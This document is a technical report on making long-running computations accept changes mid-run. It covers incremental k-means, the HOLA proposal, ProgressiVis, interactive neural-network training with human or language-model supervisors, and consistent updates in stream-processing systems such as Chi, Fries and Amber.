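*Incremental Graph Computations* proves that no bounded algorithm exists for several common questions about networks, even when the change only adds or removes a single link. One of these questions is which points can all reach one another by following the links.

Bhattacharya and colleagues' clustering algorithm keeps k centres up to date as records are added and deleted, and guarantees that the error stays within a constant factor of the best possible. Few centres change at each update. The average time per update grows roughly as kᵉ, where the designer can choose any e between 0 and 1. With e = 1/2, four times as many centres would roughly double the update time. A smaller e makes updates faster but loosens the guarantee on the error.

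This is much more informative than an index of two billion, because it covers the quality of the answer as well as the computation needed to get it. Two of its limits matter for supervision. It covers only changes to the data, with k fixed, and it assumes that the insertions and deletions don't depend on the algorithm's earlier answers. An analyst who sees a strange group and deletes the records that produced it breaks that assumption. Bhattacharya and colleagues have a version that tolerates such feedback, but its update time grows with the total number of records instead of k.

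Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, measured how much computation it takes to delete a record from a trained k-means model. They were thinking of people who withdraw consent for the use of their data, so they required the model after deletion to have the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch without that record. Graham and colleagues' definition has no such requirement.

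One of Ginart and colleagues' two methods rounds the centres to a grid in every iteration and saves the intermediate results. Removing one record from an average of thousands barely changes it, so the rounded centres usually stay the same and nothing needs recomputing. If any of them would change, the program retrains from scratch. The other method splits the records into parts, clusters each part, and then clusters the resulting centres, so a deletion affects only one part and the final step.

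Ginart and colleagues deleted 1,000 records one after another from each of six data sets. The table shows three of these data sets and the value the interruptibility index would have for changing one record.

| Data set | Records | Index | Speed-up, rounded centres | Speed-up, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype | 12,009 | 480,000 | 163 | 16 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 6,000,000 | 2.2 | 25 |
| Botnet | 1,018,298 | 112,000,000 | 584 | 71 |

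On Botnet, the average time per deletion fell from 608 seconds with retraining to about 1 second with rounded centres and 9 with split data. These averages include the initial training, which alone keeps the speed-up below roughly a thousand. This limit can't explain the result on MNIST, where the speed-up from rounding is over seventy times lower than on Celltype even though the index is over twelve times higher. MNIST has 784 numbers per record and Celltype has ten, and Ginart and colleagues' analysis predicts that rounding works less well with more numbers per record. The index can't reflect this effect because θ cancels out of it.

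The speed-ups also increased the error compared with ordinary k-means. Rounding the centres raised it by 16 percent on Celltype and 2 percent on Botnet, and splitting the data raised it by 44 and 12 percent respectively.

### Jobs of hours or days

Graham and colleagues limit their method to large data sets that take hours or days to process. People are slower than computers, and the analyst needs time to see the state of the job, change it and see the effect before it finishes. The benefit shrinks quickly as jobs get shorter. In a ten-minute job of 100 rounds, an analyst who takes three minutes to interpret a plot has missed 30 rounds, and even a perfect correction saves her less than ten minutes. If a job seems to finish instantly, she can run it again instead.

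Graham and colleagues presented the paper, a six-page proposal, at a big data conference in Boston in December 2017. It sketches a system for handling interruptions and reports no experiments. They expect the system to slow jobs down slightly, by far less than the time a rerun would take, but give no measurements. For future work, they suggest user studies in which several analysts solve similar problems with their system and with a comparable one.

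Such a study would have to check the quality of the groupings as well as the time spent. Graham and colleagues cite a warning by the computer scientist Pauli Miettinen that users of interactive data mining may steer an algorithm towards results they already expect and miss surprising ones. The analyst in the ten-hour job splits two groups because she knows they are different. If those customers have recently begun to behave alike, her correction saves time but removes the job's most useful finding.

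## How a process is built to accept a change mid-run

Graham and colleagues modeled their proposed system, HOLA (Human-Over-the-Loop Analytics), on operating systems. An operating system separates its core, the kernel, from the programs people use, which can affect the kernel only through a fixed list of requests called system calls. In HOLA, the kernel space contains the data and the running algorithm, and the user space contains the display and controls. This separation lets several analysts watch and change the same job.

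### One command, from the screen to the algorithm

Suppose the analyst sees two merged groups and wants to split them. HOLA might let her do this in virtual reality, by slicing the cluster in half with her hand. Her command would take this route:

1. An input interpreter in the user space translates the gesture into the system call hupdate, which changes a hyperparameter (here k).
2. The call enters a priority queue in the kernel space.
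3. The algorithm keeps running until it reaches a safe point, where it checks the queue and makes the change.
4. A renderer in the kernel space converts the new state into a form that the display can draw.

The full list of calls is short.

| System call | Effect |
|---|---|
| add, remove, update | Adds, removes or changes a data record |
| hupdate | Changes a hyperparameter |
| inspect | Fetches the state of the model for display |
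| pause | Pauses the algorithm |
| rewind, fforward, cspeed | Moves the display to an earlier or later frame, or changes its speed |
| open, close | Joins or leaves a session |

The analyst can see from her slice which cluster to split, but she can't pass this on through hupdate, which specifies only a hyperparameter and a model. If the program puts the new centre on a random record, the change will usually fail, as in the earlier example with 21 groups. She also has no call for moving a centre, although Graham and colleagues' definition includes changes to the model.

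When the algorithm is in round 40, the rewind call lets the analyst look at round 20 again, but no call returns the algorithm itself to an earlier state.

### The safe point

A safe point is a place in a program where its state is consistent and it can accept a change. Programmers have to mark these places by hand. Graham and colleagues show how in a short k-means program, which works as follows:

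1. Choose K random records as the starting centres.
2. If the centres have stopped moving, return the result.
3. Safe point: handle any waiting commands.
4. Assign every record to its nearest centre.
5. Move each centre to the average of its records and go back to step 2.

The safe point is sensibly placed, because a change made there applies to every record in the round, but commands have to wait for it. If a round takes six minutes, the average wait is three minutes.

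However, changing K has no effect on the program. If the analyst raises K from 20 to 21 at the safe point, the program continues with 20 centres, because only step 1 uses K. The code that handles her command would have to add a centre, or remove one if she lowered K. Graham and colleagues assumed it would do this when they calculated the interruptibility index, but their program passes the handler only the data and K, not the centres.

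Changes to the data may also fail. The handler receives the records as data_points, while the loop uses X. Unless both names refer to the same stored data, removing a record has no effect on the clustering.

The program can also lose a command at the end of the run. If the analyst sends one during the last round, the program finishes the round, finds that the centres have stopped moving and returns the result without checking the queue again. This matters because a wrong grouping is easiest to recognise once it has settled. Checking the queue again just before returning would fix this.

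An analyst using a program with these mistakes would see her command accepted and might never learn that it had done nothing. A programmer could correct all of the mistakes in this ten-line sketch in an afternoon.

### Slow, outdated and conflicting commands

In the first version of HOLA, command handling is blocking, so the algorithm stops until the handler has finished. Adding a centre takes so few steps that nobody would notice the pause. But if the command is to load a late batch of records, which takes twenty minutes, the job stops for that long. A non-blocking handler would load the batch while the rounds continue and add it at the next safe point. Graham and colleagues leave this for future research. Such a handler is harder to build because the clustering changes while it prepares the update.

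The analyst's own delay causes the same difficulty. She may study a plot from round 40 and send her command in round 43. A command to add a centre at a particular place will probably still make sense, but a command to delete cluster 12 may not if a colleague has since deleted another cluster and shifted the numbering. Graham and colleagues want to prevent outdated commands from taking precedence over more relevant ones, but they don't explain how to recognise an outdated command. One simple method would be to label each command with the round its sender was looking at, and reject the command if someone has since changed the same thing.

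A priority queue can introduce errors by reordering commands. Graham and colleagues suggest that a job on a data stream might handle data changes first, while a hyperparameter search might handle hyperparameter changes first. Suppose the analyst removes a faulty batch of records and then raises k. If the queue runs the second command first, the new centre may land on a faulty record. Handling commands in the order they arrive seems a safer default.

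If two analysts both see the merged groups and each asks to raise k by one, k rises by two and the extra centre may split a correct group. A command to set k to 21 would be harmless if sent twice, but if one analyst asks for 21 and another for 19, the later command silently overrides the earlier one.

Graham and colleagues consider giving each analyst a separate branch of the job, as the version-control system Git does for programmers, and merging the branches later. They leave open where the branches would be stored and how they would stay up to date. Merging may be the hardest part because, although Git can combine edits to different lines of a file, there is no obvious way to combine 19 centres with 21 when each set has settled around different groups.

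### Four ways to divide the work

Before HOLA, *Opening the Black Box* (Mühlbacher, Piringer and colleagues, 2014) examined how to involve people in computations that normally run to the end without them. It distinguishes feedback, which goes from the computation to the person, from control, which goes the other way. Both can concern either how the computation runs or its result.

| | Execution | Result |
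|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Whether the job is still running, which round it is in, how long it will take | The current centres, their error, how uncertain they are |
| Control | Cancelling the job or processing some parts first | Moving, merging or splitting centres between rounds |

A kill button therefore lets a person control the execution but not the result. Either kind of control requires gaps in the program where a person can act. Mühlbacher and colleagues describe four strategies for creating them.

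| Strategy | Method | Requirements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subsetting | Run the algorithm on a small part of the data, then on larger parts | Partial data that give a fair idea of the final result | All the extra runs |
| Complexity selection | Run it with fast, rough settings, then with slower, better ones | A setting that trades quality for speed | All the extra runs |
| Divide and combine | Process separate parts of the work and combine the results | Independent parts and a quick way to combine them | Some overhead for each part and each combination |
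| Dependent subdivision | Pause between steps that build on one another | An algorithm that works in such steps, as k-means does | Some overhead for each step, and the steps can't run in parallel |

Data subsetting is the most widely applicable method because it requires little knowledge of the algorithm, but it can take a lot of computation. Suppose the analyst runs her ten-hour job on 10, 20 and 40 percent of the records before running it on all of them. If the time grows in proportion to the records, she sees a complete grouping after one hour, but the extra runs add seven hours. She can run them in parallel to save time, but that takes more memory.

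Only dependent subdivision is well suited to changing the result during a run. With data subsetting or complexity selection, a change usually means going back to the smallest or roughest run. With divide and combine, a change halfway through can make the parts inconsistent. For example, if a program is converting sales figures to euros region by region and someone corrects the exchange rate after the fifth region, the first five regions' figures will still be based on the old rate.

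A programmer can often apply these strategies without rewriting the algorithm. For k-means, the controlling program runs one round per call and passes the resulting centres to the next call as its starting centres. Between calls, the analyst can add or move a centre. This also avoids the fault in Graham and colleagues' program, because every call starts with whatever centres it receives. The algorithm only has to accept a limit on the number of rounds, return its state, and accept that state as input.

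Mühlbacher and colleagues tested this approach by connecting their visualisation software to the statistical programming language R. Transferring a gigabyte of data took 0.17 seconds within one process and 8.5 seconds to another computer. Two rounds of k-means with 20 clusters on two million records took about 20 seconds, so computation caused the longer delay when both programs ran on one machine.

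Mühlbacher and colleagues also surveyed 14 common algorithms in R. All allowed at least one strategy from outside, but none accepted commands while running. Several printed text messages about their progress. A program for t-SNE, a method for drawing complex data on a plane, came closest to what the researchers wanted, because users could insert their own code to run at regular intervals. They suspect that the lack of control reflects how people normally use R, in a single-threaded command line that can't easily receive a command while it is busy.

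Some of the obstacles were small. One clustering program already accepted starting centres and needed only a parameter for the number of rounds to let users stop it after one round, make a change and continue. The survey covers one language in 2014 and can't show how common such gaps are today, but it suggests that much software needs less modification to become interruptible than it appears to.

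### One-second turns

Dividing an algorithm into rounds helps less if each round takes six minutes. ProgressiVis, a Python toolkit, therefore divides the work by time. *Progressive Analytics* (Fekete and Primet, 2016), a paper by the toolkit's developers, defines a progressive computation as one that produces a series of partial results that converge on the final result, each within a fixed time called a quantum.

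A ProgressiVis program consists of connected modules, such as one that loads a file, one that finds the lowest value and one that draws a map. A scheduler repeatedly runs each module in turn for about one second. Fekete and Primet used ProgressiVis to map taxi pick-ups in New York from 146 million records. An ordinary program would take hours to draw the map, but ProgressiVis, with five modules, drew a first version after about five seconds and kept improving it.

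ProgressiVis measures how much a module has processed in recent turns and predicts how much will fit into the next, because checking the clock after every operation would slow the module down badly. It splits each turn into at least four parts so that it can correct the estimate. When a user moves a control, the scheduler temporarily runs only the modules between that control and the display, and divides a tenth of a second among them.

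ProgressiVis uses a version of k-means that updates the centres from a small batch of records, typically 100, instead of all of them. With a million records, 10,000 batches take about as much work as one full round. If that round takes six minutes, each batch takes about 0.036 seconds, so the program could reach a safe point many times a second.

Each change may also affect the modules further down the chain. ProgressiVis tracks which records are new, changed or deleted, and each module either repairs its result or starts again. The module that finds the lowest value can compare new records with the current minimum. After a deletion, it starts again, because the deleted record may have been the minimum. K-means can usually continue, since later rounds correct the centres. A filter can hold back small movements of the centres so that the program doesn't reassign every record after each one.

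In ProgressiVis, users can drag a centre to a new place on the plot while k-means is running. Fekete and Primet tried continuing from the new position, but the results seemed worse than when they restarted with the user's centres. They note that this version of k-means passes through the records only once and never reconsiders its early choices. So even though the toolkit was built for steering, they preferred to restart after a centre was moved, much like the simple restart considered in the previous section. They give no measurements of the difference, and they didn't test whether analysts work better with ProgressiVis.

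The toolkit also has limits. If an algorithm's work grows with the square of the number of records, a single step eventually takes longer than a turn and the program stops responding. Producing partial results also adds some computation. Aviz's *ProgressiVis*, the project's web page, still gives the typical length of a turn as one second.

### Commands for a neural network in training

Neural networks are easier to interrupt than to retrain. Training consists of many gradient steps, and the end of each one is a natural safe point. In each step, the program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

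Interactive Training, the system with which Zhang and colleagues' expert adjusted a small language model's learning rate, works this way. The user enters a new learning rate on a dashboard, which sends it to a control server. The server queues the command with others of the same type. After the next gradient step, the training program collects the command, changes the rate and reports back to the server, which notifies everyone watching. Programmers who already use Hugging Face's training software can add this system with a few lines of code.

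Each command has an identifier and a status, such as "pending", "running" or "failed", so an analyst can see that a command is still waiting or didn't work. HOLA's design doesn't provide for this. However, having a separate queue for each type of command doesn't by itself guarantee that commands run in the order the user gave them. If a user saves the network and then changes the learning rate, the program might change the rate first.

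Users can also pause and resume training, reset part of the network or change the training data. They can load a checkpoint too, which gives them a true rewind that HOLA lacks. For example, if the error jumps at step 5,000, the user can return to a checkpoint from step 4,000, lower the learning rate and continue from there. Interactive Training keeps the old and new runs as separate branches, each with its own history and checkpoints, so the user can compare them or return to the old one.

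A checkpoint for a neural network has to include more than the centres and round number that suffice for k-means. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the engineering of one kind of language-model training, notes that recovery also requires the program's position in the training data. Without it, the network might see some examples twice and miss others. The survey describes a trade-off between the overhead of saving and the progress lost after an interruption. If saving takes a minute, doing it after every ten minutes of training uses about 9 percent of the time, and going back loses five minutes on average. Saving hourly uses under 2 percent, but going back loses half an hour. (Training on many machines raises further problems of consistency, which the next section covers.)

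Zhang and colleagues cite the training of Meta's language model OPT as a sign that people already intervene a great deal. The training run needed at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures, and the developers chose checkpoints by hand when the error got out of control. Live commands could make the checkpoint interventions easier, but they wouldn't prevent hardware failures from stopping the job.

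### Three small demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues tried Interactive Training in three case studies. In one, an expert beat a fixed schedule, reducing the learning rate when the training error began to swing up and down. The fixed schedule lowered the rate steadily from 0.00001 to zero. The study involved only one expert and one small model, GPT-2.

In another study, a language model replaced the expert. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set the learning rate to 0.005, which is 500 times the starting rate in the expert's study, and kept it constant unless the language model intervened. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini received the recent training record and could double the rate, halve it or leave it alone. It lowered the rate and training recovered, while a run left at 0.005 did badly. But nine halvings would bring 0.005 down to about 0.00001, and a simple rule that halved the rate whenever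 the error stopped falling might have managed that. The study therefore shows that a language model can adjust the learning rate during training, but it is weak evidence that a language model is needed to do so.

The remaining study changed the training data. NeuralOS is a network that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen image from the user's mouse and keyboard input. After it had trained for two months on scripted interactions, Zhang and colleagues put it online, collected 746 recordings of real use over 14 days and added them to a training job while it was running. NeuralOS had usually failed to open Firefox when a user clicked on it, but after this change it usually succeeded. The published evidence consists of selected examples. The improvement probably came from the new recordings, so stopping the job, adding them and continuing from a checkpoint might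 have worked equally well.

None of the three studies compares people who can change a running job with people who can only stop and restart it.

### Systems from 2026

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training 2*, have since rebuilt the system to work with more kinds of training software. Programmers now declare which settings a user may change, the permitted range of each setting, and where the safe points are. All commands go into one queue, so their order is clear, and a journal records who asked for each change and whether it succeeded. If a numerical value is outside its range, the program uses the nearest permitted one. Rejecting the value might be better, because a user who types 0.5 by mistake when the maximum is 0.01 probably doesn't want 0.01 either.

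Zhang, Pan and their colleagues demonstrated the new version with GPT-5.5 as the supervisor on five training tasks, where it made 1,207 successful changes and other control actions. In one task, a measure of error fell from 0.354 in the first run, without GPT-5.5, to 0.220 in the best of ten further runs. But each run started with a new network, and the best of ten attempts will often beat a single attempt by luck alone. They say the scores aren't controlled comparisons.

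Training also waits while GPT-5.5 composes its answer, so in this report's terms the language model is in the loop. A person using the same controls is still over the loop, because training doesn't wait for their commands.

Some supervisors need only simple controls. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a search for good training methods in which a language model checks each run every 15 minutes and can only let it continue or stop it. The model stopped 62 percent of the runs early, which cut chip use by an estimated 40 to 60 percent compared with finishing them all. A stop button may provide most of the saving when someone is trying many alternatives and needs only one good result, but it is much less useful to an analyst with one ten-hour job.

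*AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) deals with commands that become outdated because training continues while the supervising language model prepares its answer. In an experiment with a small text-generating network, the program asks for advice 100 steps before a planned intervention and discards any answer that takes more than 500 steps. Before making a change, the program checks that the current state still allows it. The program also limits how far the supervisor can change each setting at once. No answer arrived late, so the experiments didn't test how well the rule for outdated answers works.

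In the experiments with a simulated robot arm, going back to a checkpoint restores the network's weights but keeps the current settings, because restoring the old settings could bring back the fault that the supervisor had just corrected. The supervisor used this option only once.

Rao and Advani first gave the text-generating network too few training examples, so that it memorised them. Its error on new text ended at 1.97 with fixed settings and at 0.90 with the supervisor, after nine changes in three runs. They acknowledge that stopping training earlier could also have limited the damage. For the robot arm, they chose settings that made it reckless, and it reached its target without a collision in only 12 percent of attempts. The supervisor raised this to 76 percent. The experiments were small, with only three runs per condition, and Rao and Advani had created the faults themselves.

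In another run, Rao and Advani hid the record of earlier changes from the language model, which then intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it could see the record. It repeatedly adjusted the same settings before the previous adjustment had time to work, and the robot arm's success rate was 66 percent instead of 76. A single run can't establish the size of the effect. A human analyst who raises k again before the centres have settled would also be adjusting too soon.

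## Changing a computation over a large data stream

K-means and neural-network training reach a safe point after every round or step, but a computation over a large data stream has no such point. New records keep arriving, many machines share the work, and an instruction may reach one machine seconds before it reaches another.

*Chi* (Mai, Zeng et al., 2018) describes a cloud provider with more than 200,000 servers, which produce tens of petabytes of logs a day. On some of these streams, the number of events rose by tens of millions within a minute. If a job processing such a stream stops, the data that arrives in the meantime has to be stored until it can be processed.

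Engineers usually build these jobs as a dataflow, a chain or network of steps called operators. Each record enters at a source, passes through the operators and leaves at a sink. An operator may store information about earlier records, such as each customer's last five payments. A busy operator runs as several copies, or workers, on different machines. At any moment many records are in flight, meaning they have entered but not yet left.

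### One payment, two rules

Suppose a company checks each payment on two machines at the same time, one for the amount and the other for the merchant's risk score, which runs from 0 to 1. The company approves the payment only if it passes both checks. A fraud analyst then decides to allow larger payments, but only to safer merchants.

| | Amount must be below | Risk score must be below |
|---|---|---|
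| Old rule | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| New rule | 5,000 | 0.3 |

A payment of 3,000 to a merchant with a risk score of 0.5 fails the old rule because of the amount and the new rule because of the risk. But if the first machine already has the new amount limit while the second still has the old risk limit, the payment passes both checks, and the company approves it even though both rules reject it.

If 1,000 payments arrive each second and the change reaches the second machine two seconds late, about 2,000 payments get a mixed verdict. The analyst won't find the cause by looking at the settings afterwards, because both machines will have the new rule by then.

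Mixing versions can also break the program. *Fries* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline in which a model scores the merchant and a later operator combines this score with one for the customer. A developer changes the model to produce two merchant scores and changes the later operator to expect three scores in total. If a payment passes through the model before the change but reaches the later operator after it, that operator receives only two scores and may crash or produce a wrong result.

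Wang and colleagues define a consistent change using the database concept of a transaction, a group of operations that belong together. All the processing of one incoming record is one transaction, and the whole change is another. The change is consistent if every record gets the same result as it would if the entire change came either before or after it. In the example, the payment reaches the model before the change but reaches the combiner after it, which could not happen if either whole transaction came before the other.

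### Snapshots and barriers

For a change to be consistent, every machine must therefore place the same records before it and the same records after it. Computer scientists had already solved the closely related problem of saving the state of many machines so that the saved parts are consistent with each other.

In Chandy and Lamport's snapshot algorithm, one machine saves its state and sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels. When another machine receives its first marker, it saves its own state and sends markers along its outgoing channels. It also records the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels until a marker arrives there too. Those messages left their sender before the sender saved its state and arrived after the receiver saved its own. If the receiver didn't record them, a payment travelling between two machines would be missing from the snapshot.

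Recording everything in transit can take a lot of storage, so Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2020) decided against using the algorithm in their system, *Amber*. Apache Flink, a widely used stream-processing system, reduces the problem by making operators wait. Its markers, called barriers, start at the sources. When a barrier arrives on one input, the operator stops reading that input until barriers have arrived on all the others. By then it has processed every record ahead of the barriers and none behind them, so it can save its state, without the records in transit, and pass the barrier on.

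Flink can use this kind of snapshot to change a job. It takes the snapshot, kills the job, and starts the new version from the saved state. No record is processed under a mixture of old and new rules, but the stream stops during the change.

Mai and colleagues measured how long such a stop lasts. On 32 servers, they doubled the input from 30 to 60 million records a second and had each system spread the work over more operators. Flink processed nothing for five seconds, its processing delay rose to 35.6 seconds, and the job took 31 seconds to settle after the restart. They also tested Drizzle, a version of the data-processing system Spark that handles a stream in small batches and makes changes only between groups of batches. Its delay peaked at 6.1 seconds, but it took five seconds to begin reacting because the surge came in the middle of a group. These figures are a rough guide for the fraud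 analyst, because the software dates from 2018 or earlier and adding operators means moving their memory between machines, which changing a threshold doesn't require.

### Changes that travel with the data

Chi, the system that Mai and colleagues built, puts the change inside the marker and so avoids the restart. A change takes this route:

1. A controller sends a message with the new settings to every source.
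2. The message moves through the same channels as the records and keeps its place among them.
3. An operator that receives the message on one input stops reading that input until the message has arrived on all of them.
4. The operator adopts its new settings, passes the message on and continues.
5. The sinks return the message to the controller, which then knows that the change is complete.

In the payment example, both machines now switch between the same two payments. One may still switch two seconds before the other, but this no longer matters.

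In the test with doubled input, Chi's throughput didn't visibly drop. The delay peaked at 5.8 seconds and returned to normal within six seconds. To isolate the overhead, Mai and colleagues sent messages that changed nothing. Sending a hundred of them a second slowed the records by less than 20 percent, even with the processors 94 percent busy. In another test, a message passed through a dataflow with 8,192 sources in under a tenth of a second.

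The method's weakness is that the message has to queue behind the records. At the highest loads, messages that made operators wait took at least as long as the data. A developer who wants to relieve an overloaded operator has to send the fix through the same congestion. Mai and colleagues considered letting such messages go ahead of the records but decided against it, because the order of changes and records would no longer be certain.

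They suggest instead that developers can convert a message into one that doesn't make operators wait. This seems risky when the message changes a rule. An operator with two inputs could read records that follow the message on the first input before the message arrives on the second, and it would apply the old rule to them unless the developer had written extra code to prevent this.

### Pausing a job on many machines

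Kumar and colleagues built Amber, a system that handles commands before items already in the queue. It is designed for debugging, so a developer can pause a job, inspect it, change an operator and resume.

A worker in Amber receives records and commands in a single queue, and a pause command may have thousands of records ahead of it. The worker therefore divides its work between two threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. The first thread empties the queue, setting records aside for the second thread and acting on commands at once. The second thread processes the records, and after each one it checks whether the first has set a "paused" flag. If so, it saves its position and exits. The first thread keeps running, so the developer can still ask how many records the worker has processed or change the threshold of a filter. When she resumes the job, a new second thread starts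 from the saved position.

The delay before a pause is mainly the time it takes to process one record. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a fraud model needed about 25 milliseconds per payment. At that speed, a worker could take about 25 milliseconds to stop if it checks the flag after each payment, but ten seconds if it checks only after every 400. *Towards Interactive, Adaptive and Result-aware Big Data Analytics* (2022) describes Amber's performance as comparable to Spark's, so the extra checks don't seem to slow it much. According to Kumar and colleagues, an earlier debugging tool for Spark requires the developer to set breakpoints before the run begins, and cancels the run if the developer then changes the job.

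A developer can also give Amber a condition for pausing. If one record is enough to meet it, such as a Twitter user with a negative number of followers, each worker can check by itself. A condition on a total is harder. Suppose the job should pause when three workers have together found 15 matching tweets:

1. Each worker gets a target of five. One of them reaches it and stops.
2. After a short wait, a coordinator asks the other two, which stop and report three and one.
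3. Six tweets remain, so each worker gets a target of two and carries on.
4. The process repeats until the total is 15.

When the target is a sum instead of a count, a single record can overshoot it. Amber therefore lets only one worker continue when the total gets close.

The workers stop in no particular order, so their figures may not match. If one operator has sent out 50,000 records and the next has processed 48,000, the missing 2,000 are probably waiting between the two, and the difference isn't evidence that the job has lost data.

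Pausing suits a large but finite data set better than a stream. The fraud pipeline in Wang and colleagues' experiments received 1,000 payments a second and could handle about 1,600. If a developer paused it for five minutes, she would be in the loop during that time, and 300,000 payments would pile up. With spare capacity of 600 payments a second, the pipeline would then need another 500 seconds, more than eight minutes, to catch up.

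After a crash, the recovered job has to include the developer's commands. Spark recovers by recomputing lost data from the last saved stage, which would leave those commands out. Amber logs each command with its place among the records, then repeats it at the same place during recovery.

Several later systems extend this kind of control. Huang, Wang and Li built Udon, which lets a developer pause a function she has written partway through processing a single record and edit the code. In *IcedTea*, Ni, Huang and colleagues added a way for the developer, after a run, to return the job to any of her earlier interactions with it and step through what followed. Wang, Huang and colleagues describe Texera, which lets several people work on the same analysis, and discuss how different ways of sending messages to running workers trade performance against consistency.

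### Changes that overtake the data

Fries sends its messages past the waiting records, as Amber does, but also guarantees that no record is processed with a mixture of old and new settings.

If only one operator changes, and each record passes through it once, the message can go straight there. Every payment meets either the old version or the new one. If two operators on the same path change, they have to switch at the same place in the stream, but nothing before the first or after the second has to take part. Fries therefore proceeds as follows:

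1. It marks the changed operators and everything on the paths between them.
2. It divides the marked operators into connected groups.
3. It sends a fast message to the start of each group.
4. From there, an ordinary barrier moves through the group and stops at its end.

This works because a record normally follows a single path. If it passes through two changed operators, a path must connect them, so both belong to the same group and the barrier synchronizes their changes.

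The argument fails when an operator copies a record or splits it into several, since the copies or pieces can take different paths. Fries then usually has to start the barrier at that operator. Wang and colleagues identified some exceptions, such as when only one of the copies will reach a changed operator.

They compared Fries with barriers that start at the sources, on ten worker machines. Chi wasn't publicly available, so they built their own version of its method on Flink. The table gives the delay before a change took effect.

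| What changed | Fries | Barrier from the sources |
|---|---|---|
| One join, an operator that matches records from two tables | 0.05 s | 11.4 s |
| Two joins with two others between them | 1.7 s | 12.4 s |
| A fraud model after a splitting step | 48 s | 131 s |
| A filter after a splitting step and two slow models | 221 s | 236 s |

Fries makes a change much faster when the change is local, but helps very little otherwise. In one test, which closely resembles the payment example, the job copied each payment to a customer model and a merchant model, then combined the results. Changing one model took 0.16 seconds, but changing both took 11 minutes. So Fries could do least to speed up the change most likely to produce mixed verdicts.

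Changing an operator located after the point where the two branches rejoin took less than a tenth of a second, which suggests a better design for the fraud check. The two machines could attach the amount and the risk score to the payment, and a single operator at the end could apply both limits. The analyst's change would then affect only that operator. This isn't always possible, though. Mai and colleagues give a similar example in which privacy rules keep the two limits in separate data stores.

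The interruptibility index doesn't include any of these delays.

Barriers are slow partly because they have to wait for the slowest worker. In a test with a sudden surge of payments, 40 workers took an average of 30 seconds to finish the records ahead of the barrier, but the slowest took 69 seconds. It had received 62,000 payments, compared with an average of 35,000. With Fries, the delay for payments began to fall immediately, because the developer was replacing a single model with a faster one, which required no barrier.

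Overtaking the data also affects which records get the new rule. With Fries, the new rule applies to payments that were already waiting when the analyst requested the change. She will want this if she is closing a loophole. It would be wrong for a fee that applies only to payments made after midnight, because the rule would also apply to payments from 11:59 that were still in the queue. Chi's method suits the fee better because its message has a definite place in the stream. Both methods are consistent by Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires a line through the stream but doesn't specify where.

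Fast messages can also spoil a snapshot. If Flink is taking a snapshot when they arrive, it may save the old version of one operator and the new version of another, and recovering from that snapshot would restore the mixture. Fries cancels any snapshot in progress and allows no new one until its messages have arrived at the start of every group.

### Results from data that change during the run

An analyst may also want to correct the data during a long analysis, so the analysis can read one part of the data before her correction and another part after it. Yin, Riedy and Bader propose a way to reason about the result in *A New Algorithmic Model for Graph Analysis of Streaming Data*. They assume that the links in a graph, which is a network of linked points, appear and disappear throughout the analysis and that nobody can pause the stream.

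Let G be the graph when the analysis starts and C the set of changes that arrive while it runs. An output is valid if it is the correct answer for G plus some subset of C. The analyst doesn't learn which changes the subset contains.

For example, suppose a program looks for groups of accounts that share phone numbers. At the start, accounts A and B share a number, and C shares a number with neither. During the run, A's number changes, which removes the link between A and B. Then B and C start sharing a number, which adds a link between them.

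| Changes included | Groups in the output | When the graph looked like this |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B; C | At the start |
| Removal only | A; B; C | Between the changes |
| Both | A; B and C | At the end |
| Addition only | A, B and C | Never |

All four outputs are valid, including the last, which puts A and C in one group although no chain of links ever connected them. With more changes, nearly all the possible subsets match no state the graph was ever in. Twenty changes have over a million subsets, but the graph passes through only 21 states.

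The analyst can sometimes draw firmer conclusions if she knows what kinds of change arrived during the run. If links were only added, any two accounts in the same output group were connected by the end, though the output may be missing other connections. If links were only removed, any two accounts in different groups were separate by the end. If links were both added and removed, she should check that the links existed at the same time before she freezes A and C as members of one fraud ring.

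Her own corrections count as changes too. If she deletes a faulty link during the run, the output may still include that link and be valid. To be sure the output reflects the deletion, she needs an analysis that starts after it. That analysis needn't process the whole graph again, because Yin, Riedy and Bader extend their model to algorithms that update a result only around the changed links. They also show that no stronger guarantee is possible unless the program can read the graph as it was at a single moment, which requires something like a snapshot.

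*A Runtime System for Interruptible Query Processing* (Eymer, Dexter and colleagues, 2024) presents PitStop, which divides a database into small partitions. A request searching the data can pause at the end of any partition while the processor works on another request. "Interruptible" has another meaning here, because the system itself interrupts the request and later resumes it unchanged.

Suppose a database has six accounts in a fixed order and receives three requests. The first looks for account 6, the second reads account 3, and the third is an analyst's correction that sets account 3 to 200. With two processors and no interruptions, the correction can't start until one of the earlier requests has finished. In PitStop, it can start as soon as either of them pauses. The results are still the same as if the database had handled the requests one at a time in their order of arrival. The second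 request returns the old value, and any later read of account 3 returns 200.

The analyst therefore knows which answers include her correction. The subset model can't guarantee this. Eymer and colleagues built PitStop by modifying the graph database Neo4j. They report that delays fell and throughput rose by a factor of ten to a hundred in some tests with fluctuating load.

### Corrections that arrive late

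Fries applies a change only to future records, so even a change that takes effect in milliseconds leaves earlier results as they are. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Noria, a system that keeps the answers to database queries up to date. When a user changes a query's definition, Noria recomputes the answer from all the stored data.

After a change, it is often enough to recompute only the results that the change could affect. Suppose fraudsters discover at 10:00 that the company approves nearly everything under 1,000, and the analyst lowers the limit to 800 at 10:20. At 1,000 payments a second, 1.2 million payments have gone through in the meantime. Rechecking them all with the company's spare capacity of 600 a second would take 33 minutes. But the new limit can only change the verdict on payments between 800 and 1,000. If those are 3 percent of the total, the company has to recheck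 only 36,000 payments, which takes one minute.

Other results may depend on those verdicts. For example, the company can correct a merchant's count of approved payments by subtraction, but it may have to recompute the merchant's largest approved payment.

An operator that remembers earlier records can spread an error to later ones. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, the customer model scores each payment using the customer's five most recent payments, including the current one. If the analyst corrects the amount of an old payment, the scores of that payment and the customer's next four may change. The merchant model works in the same way, so the correction also affects the merchant's next four payments. At most nine payments need a new verdict, even if millions more have arrived since.

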